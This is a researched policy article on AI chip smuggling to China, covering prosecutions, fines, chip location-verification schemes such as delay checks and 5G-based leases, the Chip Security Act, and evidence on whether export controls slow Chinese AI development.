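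Malaysia has chosen a simpler legal route. In July 2025 its government announced that exports and transfers of Nvidia chips would require a permit, CryptoRank reported. A trader who moves servers on to China without one breaks Malaysian law, so prosecutors don't have to prove that a supplier or employer was deceived. Thai police also enforce their own country's law, so an American licence requirement alone doesn't give them a reason to inspect a shipment.

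### What the totals count

On 17 November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) said that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling. Prosecutors added Shuwei Shao to the Super Micro case in December, which would bring the total to 18. Most of the large cases have yet to reach a verdict.

Gerut counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in the 12 months to May 2026 for illegally supplying China with semiconductor technology, but most of it came from two companies whose cases were not about AI chips. Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending $126 million worth of chipmaking equipment to China through a South Korean subsidiary. Cadence Design Systems agreed to pay BIS $95 million, plus fines and forfeitures to the Justice Department. It admitted that employees had transferred chip-design technology to a Chinese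 university whose supercomputers, in the US government's view, support nuclear-weapons simulation.

Both were established companies with a paper trail and enough money to pay the fines. The firms in the AI chip cases are mostly resellers and front companies, so a record year for fines is weak evidence of how much risk a chip smuggler faces.

Kessler told Congress that BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. This comparison makes 2025 look better than it should because penalties were unusually low in 2024. In 2023, the hard-drive maker Seagate alone paid $300 million. Annual totals depend heavily on when one or two big settlements close.

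### Is the fine bigger than the profit?

The maximum civil penalty for an export violation is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Applied paid the maximum. Suppose a company considering the same shipment expected a 25% chance of detection, the share of chip smuggling that Epoch AI assumes comes to light, and a maximum fine every time it was caught:

0.25 × $252 million = $63 million

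That is half the value of the goods. An industry executive put the usual markup on smuggled chips in 2025 at 30–50%, so a smuggler facing these odds would lose money on average or at best break even. A batch that sold for double its purchase price, like one on Epoch AI's list, would still be profitable.

The real odds are better for the smuggler, because a scheme reported in a newspaper does not necessarily end in a fine. If only one detected scheme in five led to the maximum penalty, the overall chance of that penalty would be 5% and the expected fine would be a tenth of the shipment's value, well below the usual markup. The government also has to collect the money. Hao Global, the front company in Houston, had virtually no assets, so most of a $320 million fine on its $160 million scheme would have gone unpaid.

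A large fine is more likely to deter a large server builder than a front company. If the builder earns 10% on a $126 million sale, a $252 million fine is 20 times its profit, and even a 5% chance of paying it cancels the gain. But BIS would have to show that the builder had knowledge of the diversion, which makes large builders harder to hold liable than the front companies that cannot pay such a fine.

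Prison deters some people whom fines do not. The owner of a company with no assets can still be imprisoned, and he cannot offset a prison sentence by charging customers more, as he could with a fine. But prison deters only people whom a court can reach, and two of the four men charged in the Super Micro case are fugitives.

Established companies probably fear losing business more than anything else. BIS can bar a company from exporting, and a server builder that lost its supply of Nvidia chips would soon have little to sell. Officials may hesitate to use that power against a major manufacturer because the consequences would be so severe and would also hurt honest customers.

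Peters wants Congress to raise the maximum fine, and points out that the law on arms exports allows about $1.2 million per transaction. Matching that figure would raise the maximum only for small deals, because fines can already reach twice the value of the transaction, which is more than $1.2 million for any shipment worth over $600,000. For large deals, a better chance of being caught would deter smuggling more than a higher maximum fine.

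### Which proposals fit the cases?

More staff would help most with the checks that BIS has had to ration. According to Gerut, Congress has already approved another $44 million for the agency and provided for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. The spending looks cheap because, by Peters' figures, BIS enforcement brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in fiscal 2025, more than three times its funding. But more agents alone would not have got Super Micro's records to the Singapore police.

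The cases support rewards for informants more strongly than the little attention they get would suggest. A tip led agents to the New Jersey warehouse in the Houston case, and another started the Singapore investigation. Neither informant is known to have received any money. The US securities regulator pays informants 10–30% of what it collects in large cases, and a bill called the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar scheme at BIS. At those rates, a tip that led to a penalty the size of Applied's would earn the informant between $25 million and $76 million. Even a small fraction of that might persuade a warehouse worker in Johor to report things that American agents can't see. But BIS would need people to sort the good tips from the bad, and its staff already have too many leads.

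A register of chips would record who owns each one and require owners to report every sale. It would have been awkward for Aperia, which could not have told Dell that it was the end user while reporting sales to Superphi. A register also makes random inspection efficient. If a tenth of an operator's servers are missing and an inspector picks 30 entries at random, the chance that all 30 are present is:

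0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

Thirty checks would have a 96% chance of exposing the gap, and the chance is almost the same for an operator with 17,000 servers as for one with 1,000. The inspector would have to see each server checked running, because some could be dummies like those in the Super Micro case. Smugglers could still use false owners, and a register kept only by the United States would depend on foreign companies filing honest reports.

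FDD wants Congress to impose stronger due-diligence duties on sellers. The Taiwan case suggests that one more visit before the sale would add little. Requiring someone from outside the sales department to revisit the site six months later would be harder to defeat, because smugglers would have to maintain a convincing fake data centre long after the real servers had left. BIS has made a modest start on holding companies responsible for what happens later. According to Peters, the engineering company Exyte received a $1.5 million penalty for failing to prevent transfers to listed companies inside a foreign country.

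FDD also wants to limit Chinese companies' purchases of advanced chips inside the United States, where buyers need no export licence. That would close a gap, but it would not have stopped Hao Global, which had a Texan owner.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee considered 21 bills in one session in April 2026, and Gerut counted eight more on AI and export controls, including the Chip Security Act on location checks. In early December lawmakers were weighing stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill. Many such proposals deal with which chips may be sold and to whom, and the same 299 people would have more to enforce if those limits were tightened.

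### Industry's objections

Chip companies argue that they cannot monitor buyers several resales away, and that heavy compliance duties would slow legitimate orders and push foreign customers towards other suppliers. The first argument is strong when the supplier has never heard of the final buyer, but weaker for an order of several hundred servers, where a follow-up visit to check on them would cost a few thousand dollars on a sale worth tens of millions.

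Nvidia also told Gerut that diversion is "a recipe for failure" because the company provides no service or support for diverted systems. The lack of support may discourage a company that wants to run ten thousand of the newest chips as one machine, but it matters less to the buyer of a few H100s, who can use an independent repair shop.

Businesses also complain that the rules keep changing. Their best example is President Trump's H200 decision, which came the same day the Houston guilty plea was announced. Elly Rostoum, a former National Security Council official, told CyberScoop that smugglers should face prosecution even when some sales are legal, because a black market undermines any attempt to control who gets the chips. Even so, a sales manager who expects a banned chip to be legal next year may well take compliance less seriously.

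## Can a chip be made to prove where it is?

BIS has too few officials abroad to visit most of the places where American AI chips are supposed to be. A cheaper check would measure how long each chip takes to answer a message. The method is good at confirming that a chip is outside China, but much weaker at finding one that has disappeared.

### Timing a signal

An advanced AI chip holds a secret cryptographic key that no other chip has. To check the chip's location, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. Only a machine with the key can produce the signature, and the number is new each time, so nobody can replay an old answer. The landmark times the round trip.

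No signal outruns light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so:

distance ≤ (speed × time) ÷ 2

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen to a landmark in Singapore therefore needs at least:

2 × 2,600 ÷ 300 ≈ 17 milliseconds

Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, which raises the minimum to 26 milliseconds, and real cables add further delay because they do not run straight. If a reply arrives in 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,200 km away and cannot be in Shenzhen.

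A slow reply shows much less than a fast one, because delays can only make a chip look further away. A 30-millisecond reply might come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Singapore with a congested connection. Timing can therefore establish that a chip is outside China, but not that it is inside. To reduce the effect of delays, the landmark can send several challenges and rely on the fastest reply.

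Nearby locations are harder to rule out. Hanoi is about 330 km from the Chinese city of Nanning, so a landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within about 2 milliseconds to rule Nanning out. Ordinary internet equipment can easily add that much delay. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company that rents servers in Malaysia would pass every check.

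Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could use private fibre and fast connections to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This can defeat a generous time limit, although the signal still cannot travel faster than light. If a landmark in Singapore accepts replies within 40 milliseconds because many honest customers have slow connections, a chip in Shenzhen with a direct cable could pass. An attacker who takes control of the landmark can also report false times.

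### Combining remote checks with visits

Because every method has gaps, Avellar and Grunewald propose combining several. Delay checks would run continuously, occasional video inspections would confirm the results, and inspectors would visit only the riskiest sites or those where something looked wrong. BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor could do most of this within about a year. The ratings below are the paper's judgements, not results of trials.

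| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay check | High | Gives no information until the chip is installed and online |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | The owner may stage or fake the video |
| Video walk directed by an auditor | Medium | The same, though unexpected instructions make it harder |
| Random return of chips | High | Needs a register of chips and trained staff to receive them |
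| Site inspection | High | Expensive, and vulnerable to dummy equipment |

In a guided video walk, an employee carries a camera through the data centre while the auditor says where to go. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular server or hold up a code, and it would be difficult to prepare a recording that matched these requests. If fixed cameras were used instead, each would carry a cryptographic certificate and stand in view of another camera, which would film anyone who tampered with it. AI-generated video is a growing threat to both methods.

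Site inspectors have to check people as well as machines. In the Super Micro case, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection of the dummy servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend getting the names and credentials of the company's representatives beforehand. The most reliable test of the equipment would be to switch on a chip and have it sign a challenge.

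In a random return, BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A chip already in Shenzhen would be hard to bring back in time. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 A100s and H100s, so removing a few more would be little burden.

The delay check can't locate chips during shipping and storage, which is a serious gap because smugglers often divert chips before anyone installs them, as in the Houston case. But if a company buys 1,000 servers in January and none has responded to the check by June, the seller has a good reason to visit. This depends on a register of which chips to expect and where. The check would probably be most useful for helping inspectors decide which sites to visit first.

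### Tying a chip to a mobile network

A chip's reply normally passes through the server's operating system, drivers and network card before it reaches the internet. Each adds a delay that varies from one message to the next. The time limit has to allow for slow replies from chips that haven't been smuggled, and each extra millisecond lets a smuggled chip be about 100 km farther away, measured along the fibre, without failing the check.

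*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes avoiding the server by building a 5G radio into the same package as the chip. Each approved data centre would have a private mobile cell, run by a licensed phone company rather than the chip's owner. The chip would answer challenges through that cell, and the checker would compare its reply with the phone company's record of which cell the chip was using. A smuggler could move the chip to China and relay its messages to the approved cell by fibre, but the answers would arrive late.

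Each successful check gives the chip a lease, or permission to keep computing for a short time. If the lease runs out, the chip stops until it passes another check. Cutting off the radio also stops it.

The researchers simulated 20 cells with 1,000 checks in each. The time limit was 2.60 milliseconds above the fastest honest reply, so at the speed of light in fibre, a relay could hide for about:

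200 × 2.60 ÷ 2 = 260 km

With an ordinary 5G service, the gap was 39.28 milliseconds, or more than 3,900 km. That estimate is pessimistic because it assumes every relayed message is as fast as the fastest honest one. The next table shows what share of relayed replies each system rejected.

| Length of the relay | 5G CATS | Ordinary 5G |
|---|---|---|
| None (honest chip) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 250 km | 98.8% | 0.1% |
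| 1,000 km | 100% | 0.4% |
| 1,500 km | 100% | 51% |
| 2,000 km | 100% | 100% |

On these figures, even ordinary 5G would detect a chip in Shenzhen whose owner relayed its messages to a cell in Singapore. The special design is more useful for closer places on either side of a border, such as Hanoi and Nanning.

Honest chips fail about one check in a thousand. An earlier system called PowerCATS, which times signals over power lines, permanently locks a chip after a failure. At that failure rate, the chance that an honest chip fails at least once in 1,000 checks is:

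1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

When Rajaraman and colleagues applied a permanent lock to their simulated results, it disabled 11 of the 20 honest chips. With leases, no honest chip stopped for longer than one check. The system also flagged any chip that failed nine or more of its last 1,000 checks. This rule flagged every chip with a relay of 100 km or more and none of the honest ones.

The evidence for 5G CATS is still thin, because nobody has built it. The simulation put one chip in each cell, whereas a real data centre has thousands, and it assumed no other traffic and a clear line of sight. It left out two features that should speed up replies, and it did not test the comparison with the phone company's records. The result also depends on the phone company's network settings. With a slower setting, a relay could go undetected over a distance of 973 km. The researchers have not worked out how to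 set the time limit for each site without interference from the chip's owner.

### What Nvidia has deployed

Nvidia already uses a simpler system. Its Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That coverage is still small, since Megaspeed alone imported 136,000 Nvidia chips. The software combines status data from the servers with signal delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. Avellar and Grunewald say the location function was due to appear first on Blackwell chips, though researchers had already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

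Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary tool. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it, but gave no start date (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies, such as Megaspeed, that mainly rent out AI chips. In Southeast Asia, cloud providers reportedly have to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

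This is a condition of doing business with Nvidia, not a legal duty. It also doesn't cover many of the buyers in the smuggling cases, such as Hao Global and Janford Realtor, which were American companies rather than foreign neoclouds.

Rajaraman and colleagues point out that the software runs on the operator's own servers, so the operator can disable or remove it. An honest company might also do so while repairing a server. But Nvidia would know which customer's chips had stopped reporting, and it could refuse to sell that customer more. That threat would probably work well with a growing cloud company but badly with a front company that planned to buy only once.

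### Keys, costs and honest customers

A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could put it in another machine in Singapore and let that machine answer. More careful timing would not expose this, because timing shows only where the key is. However, each chip has its own key, so the smuggler would have to repeat the extraction for every chip, which is worthwhile only if each extraction costs much less than the chip. A flaw that let someone copy thousands of keys remotely would be far more damaging.

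Cost is a weak objection to delay checks. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware (the software built into the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. The upper annual figure is the price of about 45 of the servers in the Earthmade case. The 5G design would cost more because it needs a new chip package, and a private mobile cell at every site.

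The effect on privacy depends on how much the software collects. A delay check alone reveals that a particular chip answered at a particular time from within a certain distance, and it doesn't need to read the customer's data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports mandatory checks, says they protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That seems right for timing alone, but status data from a server could reveal more, such as how heavily a customer uses its chips.

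Some chips will fail a location check even though they are where they should be. If one in a thousand did, a fleet the size of Megaspeed's would produce 136 false alarms in every round of checks. Repeating the check would clear nearly all of them if the failures were unrelated, but a broken cable can cut off a whole data centre and make all its chips fail together. A false alarm does little harm when the only consequence is an enquiry from Nvidia.

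Chips already sold are a bigger problem. An update could add delay checks to some of them, as the H100 prototype suggests, but someone who has smuggled a server to China has no reason to install it. Location checks would do little to find the chips smuggled so far. But if honest owners of older chips registered and updated them, investigators would have fewer missing chips to trace.

### Reporting a location or disabling the chip

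A system that only reports a chip's location leaves a person to decide what to do about it, but under 5G CATS, a chip that fails its check stops working. This design could let the United States or a phone company shut down a hospital's computers in Malaysia, by mistake or in a political dispute.

From the start, American lawmakers discussed both tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from booting up. In 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, told Reuters that he was planning a bill that would direct regulators to require both.

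Such proposals worried Beijing, and on 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20 chip. A back door is a hidden way to enter or control a machine without its owner's permission. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls to track chips and American experts' claims that the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had a back door.

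Nvidia denied that its chips had a back door or kill switch, and argued that building one in would help hackers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The group says that it agrees and that the proposed American law explicitly forbids all three.

A delay check that the manufacturer discloses is not a back door, because the chip only signs a number and accepts no commands. A foreign buyer still has reason to be cautious, because the check needs software that answers network messages, and any such software can have flaws. The buyer must also trust that a later update will not add a way to shut the chip down. Independent inspection of the code would ease part of this concern, but probably not enough to satisfy Beijing. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the back-door accusation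 may have served a commercial purpose even if the fear was genuine.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check, but it was not yet law on 9 December 2026. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

It has since become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add it, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that a senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December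 and that the House could vote that week. The Senate must also pass the bill, and the president must sign it.

The version the committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent to or transferred within foreign countries. The mechanism need not be a delay check. A US House of Representatives draft of July 2025 listed three main options: periodic audits at the buyer's site, periodic certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and timing by a landmark server. The Commerce Department could also approve other methods. Faisal describes the choice in December as location tracking or inventory monitoring.

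That flexibility helps a military site that cannot connect its machines to the internet. It also means a weak rule could comply with the Act. If the Commerce Department accepted certificates, for example, it would be relying on paperwork again, although an American company that signed a false certificate would be easier to punish than a front company in Malaysia.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), whose writer claims no legal expertise, makes two good points about the March text. The text calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. It also doesn't require the Commerce Department to keep a register of where exported chips are and who has them.

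The March text also sets long deadlines. It allows two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the final law kept these deadlines and the president signed it in December 2026, basic checks would be due by December 2027 and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who now co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that foreign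 neoclouds would have to use its tracking software, which makes it hard to argue that basic location checks are infeasible.

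## Has evasion defeated the controls?

Tracking chips is worth the expense only if the controls still hold China back, and people who know the trade well disagree about whether they do. In May 2025 Jensen Huang called the controls "a failure", saying they had spurred on Chinese rivals while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to 50%. Chris McGuire, the former US official ChinaTalk interviewed, thinks the controls work despite the leaks, because China still has far too few good chips. Grunewald's estimates suggest that smuggling and offshore rental have undone a large part of the controls' effect, but that better enforcement could restore much of it.

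### How much computing power does China have?

Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100e is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the world total was roughly 22 million. China's legal imports and its own chips came to another 1.2 million:

(1,200,000 + 660,000) ÷ 22,000,000 ≈ 8.5%

Without the smuggled chips, China's share would have been about 5.5%. Smuggling therefore increased the computing power inside China by more than half, a serious leak, but the country still had less than a tenth of the world's total. Including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would bring China's share to a little over 10%. McGuire put the American share at well over 50% in 2025.

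The controls don't explain the whole difference, because American companies have also spent far more on data centres. But several Chinese developers say they lack chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip bans, not money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model has less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

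Developers can also use a chip shortage as an excuse for a weaker model, so prices are better evidence. At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $840,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

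Those are asking prices from one unnamed person. Eight chips at the price Northwestern Polytechnical University paid that same month would cost about 3.5 million, which is still well above the roughly 2 million that a whole server apparently cost in 2025. Worldwide demand may account for part of the rise, but a buyer who could order from Nvidia would have little reason to pay three times last year's price.

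People often defend leaky controls by arguing that smugglers can't supply enough chips in one place for a large training run. The largest single-broker deal on Epoch AI's list was indeed far smaller than ByteDance's planned rental in Malaysia. However, McGuire says the US government's own analysis assumed China could link large numbers of weaker chips without losing performance. If that assumption is right, the total supply matters more than the size of any one delivery.

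### How far behind are Chinese models?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI (2026) treated models as exam candidates and tasks as questions, and estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

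GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. Each additional 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI's newest overall assessment, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), suggests a smaller gap of six months. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Both figures are close to the long-run average. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

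The result depends heavily on the test. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was level with American models only two months old. GLM-5.2 matched the American models on school mathematics competitions, where all the models score above 95%. But it scored 42% on a private CAISI test of rewriting a program in another language, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%. The private test is probably the better guide, because a developer can't prepare for questions it has never seen.

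In July 2026 many people thought China had closed the AI gap with the United States. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best American models at building web pages in a public ranking, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated the model's release as a turning point. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

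British and American government testers soon found that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), each model tried to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases on average, and K3 did so in none.

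By December Chinese models had fallen in the general rankings too. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held all top ten places in the index published by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap was only four points, but Artificial Analysis has since given more weight to private questions and long, complex tasks, at which Chinese models are weaker. The recent change is more informative, with the gap growing from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one.

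Chinese models had also lost their reputation for being cheap to run. GLM-5.4 scored 42 points at an average of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at $1.01. In July, ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) had summarised a Bloomberg Intelligence report that credited Chinese developers with a leaner approach than their American rivals.

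### Why the gap alone proves little

None of these measurements shows how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls, or without the leaks. A rough calculation shows how much else must be involved. The computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year. The United States has at least five times as much as Chinese companies, counting the chips they rent abroad. If computing power were all that mattered, China's lag would be:

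log 5 ÷ log 4 ≈ 1.16 years, or 14 months

The difference in computing power can be much larger between individual companies. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American laboratory has more than 36 times DeepSeek's computing power, which by the same formula would put DeepSeek two and a half years behind. The measured lag is six to eight months, so Chinese developers are compensating for much of their shortage of computing power. They have excellent researchers and good algorithms, they can read what American laboratories publish, and they distil American models.

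The gap can therefore be small even if the controls work quite well, and a wide gap might have causes other than the controls. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Joachim Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips and distillation. They consider distillation especially important because its effect may be large and American companies could do a lot to stop it.

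The timing of the recent slowdown doesn't show what caused it either. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, blames chip controls and the crackdown on distillation. But the new remote-access rule gives existing data centres until February 2027 to comply, so it can hardly explain scores from early December. Huxiu gives more weight to the rapid series of American releases that autumn.

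Slightly more direct evidence comes from traces of Blackwell chips in the weights of six recent Chinese models, which suggest that leading developers still depend on American hardware, whether smuggled or rented. If both routes had been closed, these models would probably have been worse or come out later, though nobody has a good estimate of how much later.

### What happened when Washington allowed the H200?

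The December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales should have made a useful experiment. If Chinese companies smuggle chips because they can't buy them legally, smuggling ought to fall once they can. But Beijing held up most of the imports:

| Stage | H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Licensed by the United States | Up to about 1 million |
| Imports Beijing was considering in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 |
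| In mainland China in November | About 40,000 |

The first figure assumes that each of the ten Chinese companies the US government had approved by May got the largest allowance James mentions, 100,000 chips. The last is Grunewald's estimate, which fits the reported deliveries. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), and AsiaOne says that several large companies had received that many by November. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS was still telling Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

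The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $22,500 each, the price Hao Global paid for H100s in 2024, 600,000 chips would cost $13.5 billion, but Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in its third quarter. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the sales, or the true number is lower.

Beijing held the chips back mainly because it did not want Chinese companies to depend more on American technology. AsiaOne reports that in July Beijing was prepared to let them buy some H200s for training, but wanted them to run finished models on Chinese processors. The two governments' conditions also conflicted. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) says that Washington required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to use new Nvidia chips only in their overseas operations.

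Too few H200s arrived to properly test whether legal sales replace smuggling. Epoch AI notes that demand for black-market chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted its ban on the H20 in July 2025, though it is unclear whether demand recovered after Beijing blocked those imports too. The apparent fall is modest evidence that legal chips displace smuggled ones.

The higher prices of autumn 2026 show that Chinese buyers still wanted more chips than they could get, but not whether smuggling rose or fell. Prices could have risen because demand grew, or because smugglers delivered less after the arrests in California, Singapore and Taiwan. Some H200s reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. If the United States had licensed those chips, the intermediaries may have been evading a Chinese rule rather than an American one.

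### Can Huawei replace Nvidia?

Jordamøn argues that Chinese planners learned from the controls not to rely on American chips, because Washington might revoke access, restore it and revoke it again. China is certainly investing in its own chip industry. It started a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024, and SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre chip capacity in 2026. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips that year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and its newest chip helps run DeepSeek V4 for users.

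The controls probably sped up China's push to make its own chips, since Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia chips are much better customers for Huawei, but they did not start it. China's 2024 state chip fund was the third of its kind, the first dates from 2014, and Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 three years before the chip controls. The United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make advanced chips, which slows Huawei down. Removing the limits on Nvidia's sales while keeping the limits on machinery would hurt Huawei, which is a better argument for Nvidia's position than the claim that controls achieve nothing.

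Huawei's output has grown faster than some sceptics expected. In autumn 2025 McGuire cited a forecast of 600,000 Ascends for 2026, and Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million. If a 910C equals 0.8 of an H100 and each of the newer 950s about half:

430,000 × 0.8 + 1,070,000 × 0.5 ≈ 880,000 H100e

That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025, though some of these chips rely on smuggled or stockpiled memory. It is only about 4% of the world's computing power at the start of the year.

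Quality is the harder problem. According to McGuire, Huawei's published plans include no chip better than the 910C until the end of 2027, when Nvidia expects to sell one 26 times as fast as Huawei's best. He calculated that Huawei would have to make about 200 million chips in 2027 to match Nvidia's output. Even with generous assumptions about how many chips work, that would take 11 million wafers, compared with the roughly 17 million TSMC makes each year for all its customers.

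Jensen Huang has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. McGuire calls this patently false and points out that the industry now has a reason to exaggerate China's progress, because Washington allows sales of chips only slightly better than China's own. Black-market prices support McGuire's view. If Huawei's chips were plentiful and nearly as good as Nvidia's, companies would not pay several million yuan for a server with H200s, a chip that Nvidia announced in 2023. Huawei's prices rose by about 20% in spring 2026 after ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba placed large orders, which suggests that Huawei can't meet demand.

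### What would closing the leak achieve?

The largest smuggling operations should be easier to stop than small deals, because few companies can supply thousands of servers. The allegations about Super Micro and Megaspeed dominate Epoch AI's list. If they are broadly right, closer scrutiny of a few dozen very large customers would have stopped most of the smuggling that has come to light, even if traders had still carried cards in their luggage.

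But by Epoch AI's median estimate, the H200s reported to be in Hong Kong have almost as much computing power as all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025. They need only Beijing's approval to enter the mainland. Chinese companies can also buy slower chips without limit. AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million Nvidia graphics cards designed to comply with the rules, for over $35 billion. If each card were just under the American speed limit, 3 million of them would have as much computing power as about 900,000 H100s.

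Better enforcement could remove a large part of China's supply of AI chips and still have less effect than a single decision by the Chinese government on imports, or by the US government on which chips Nvidia may sell.
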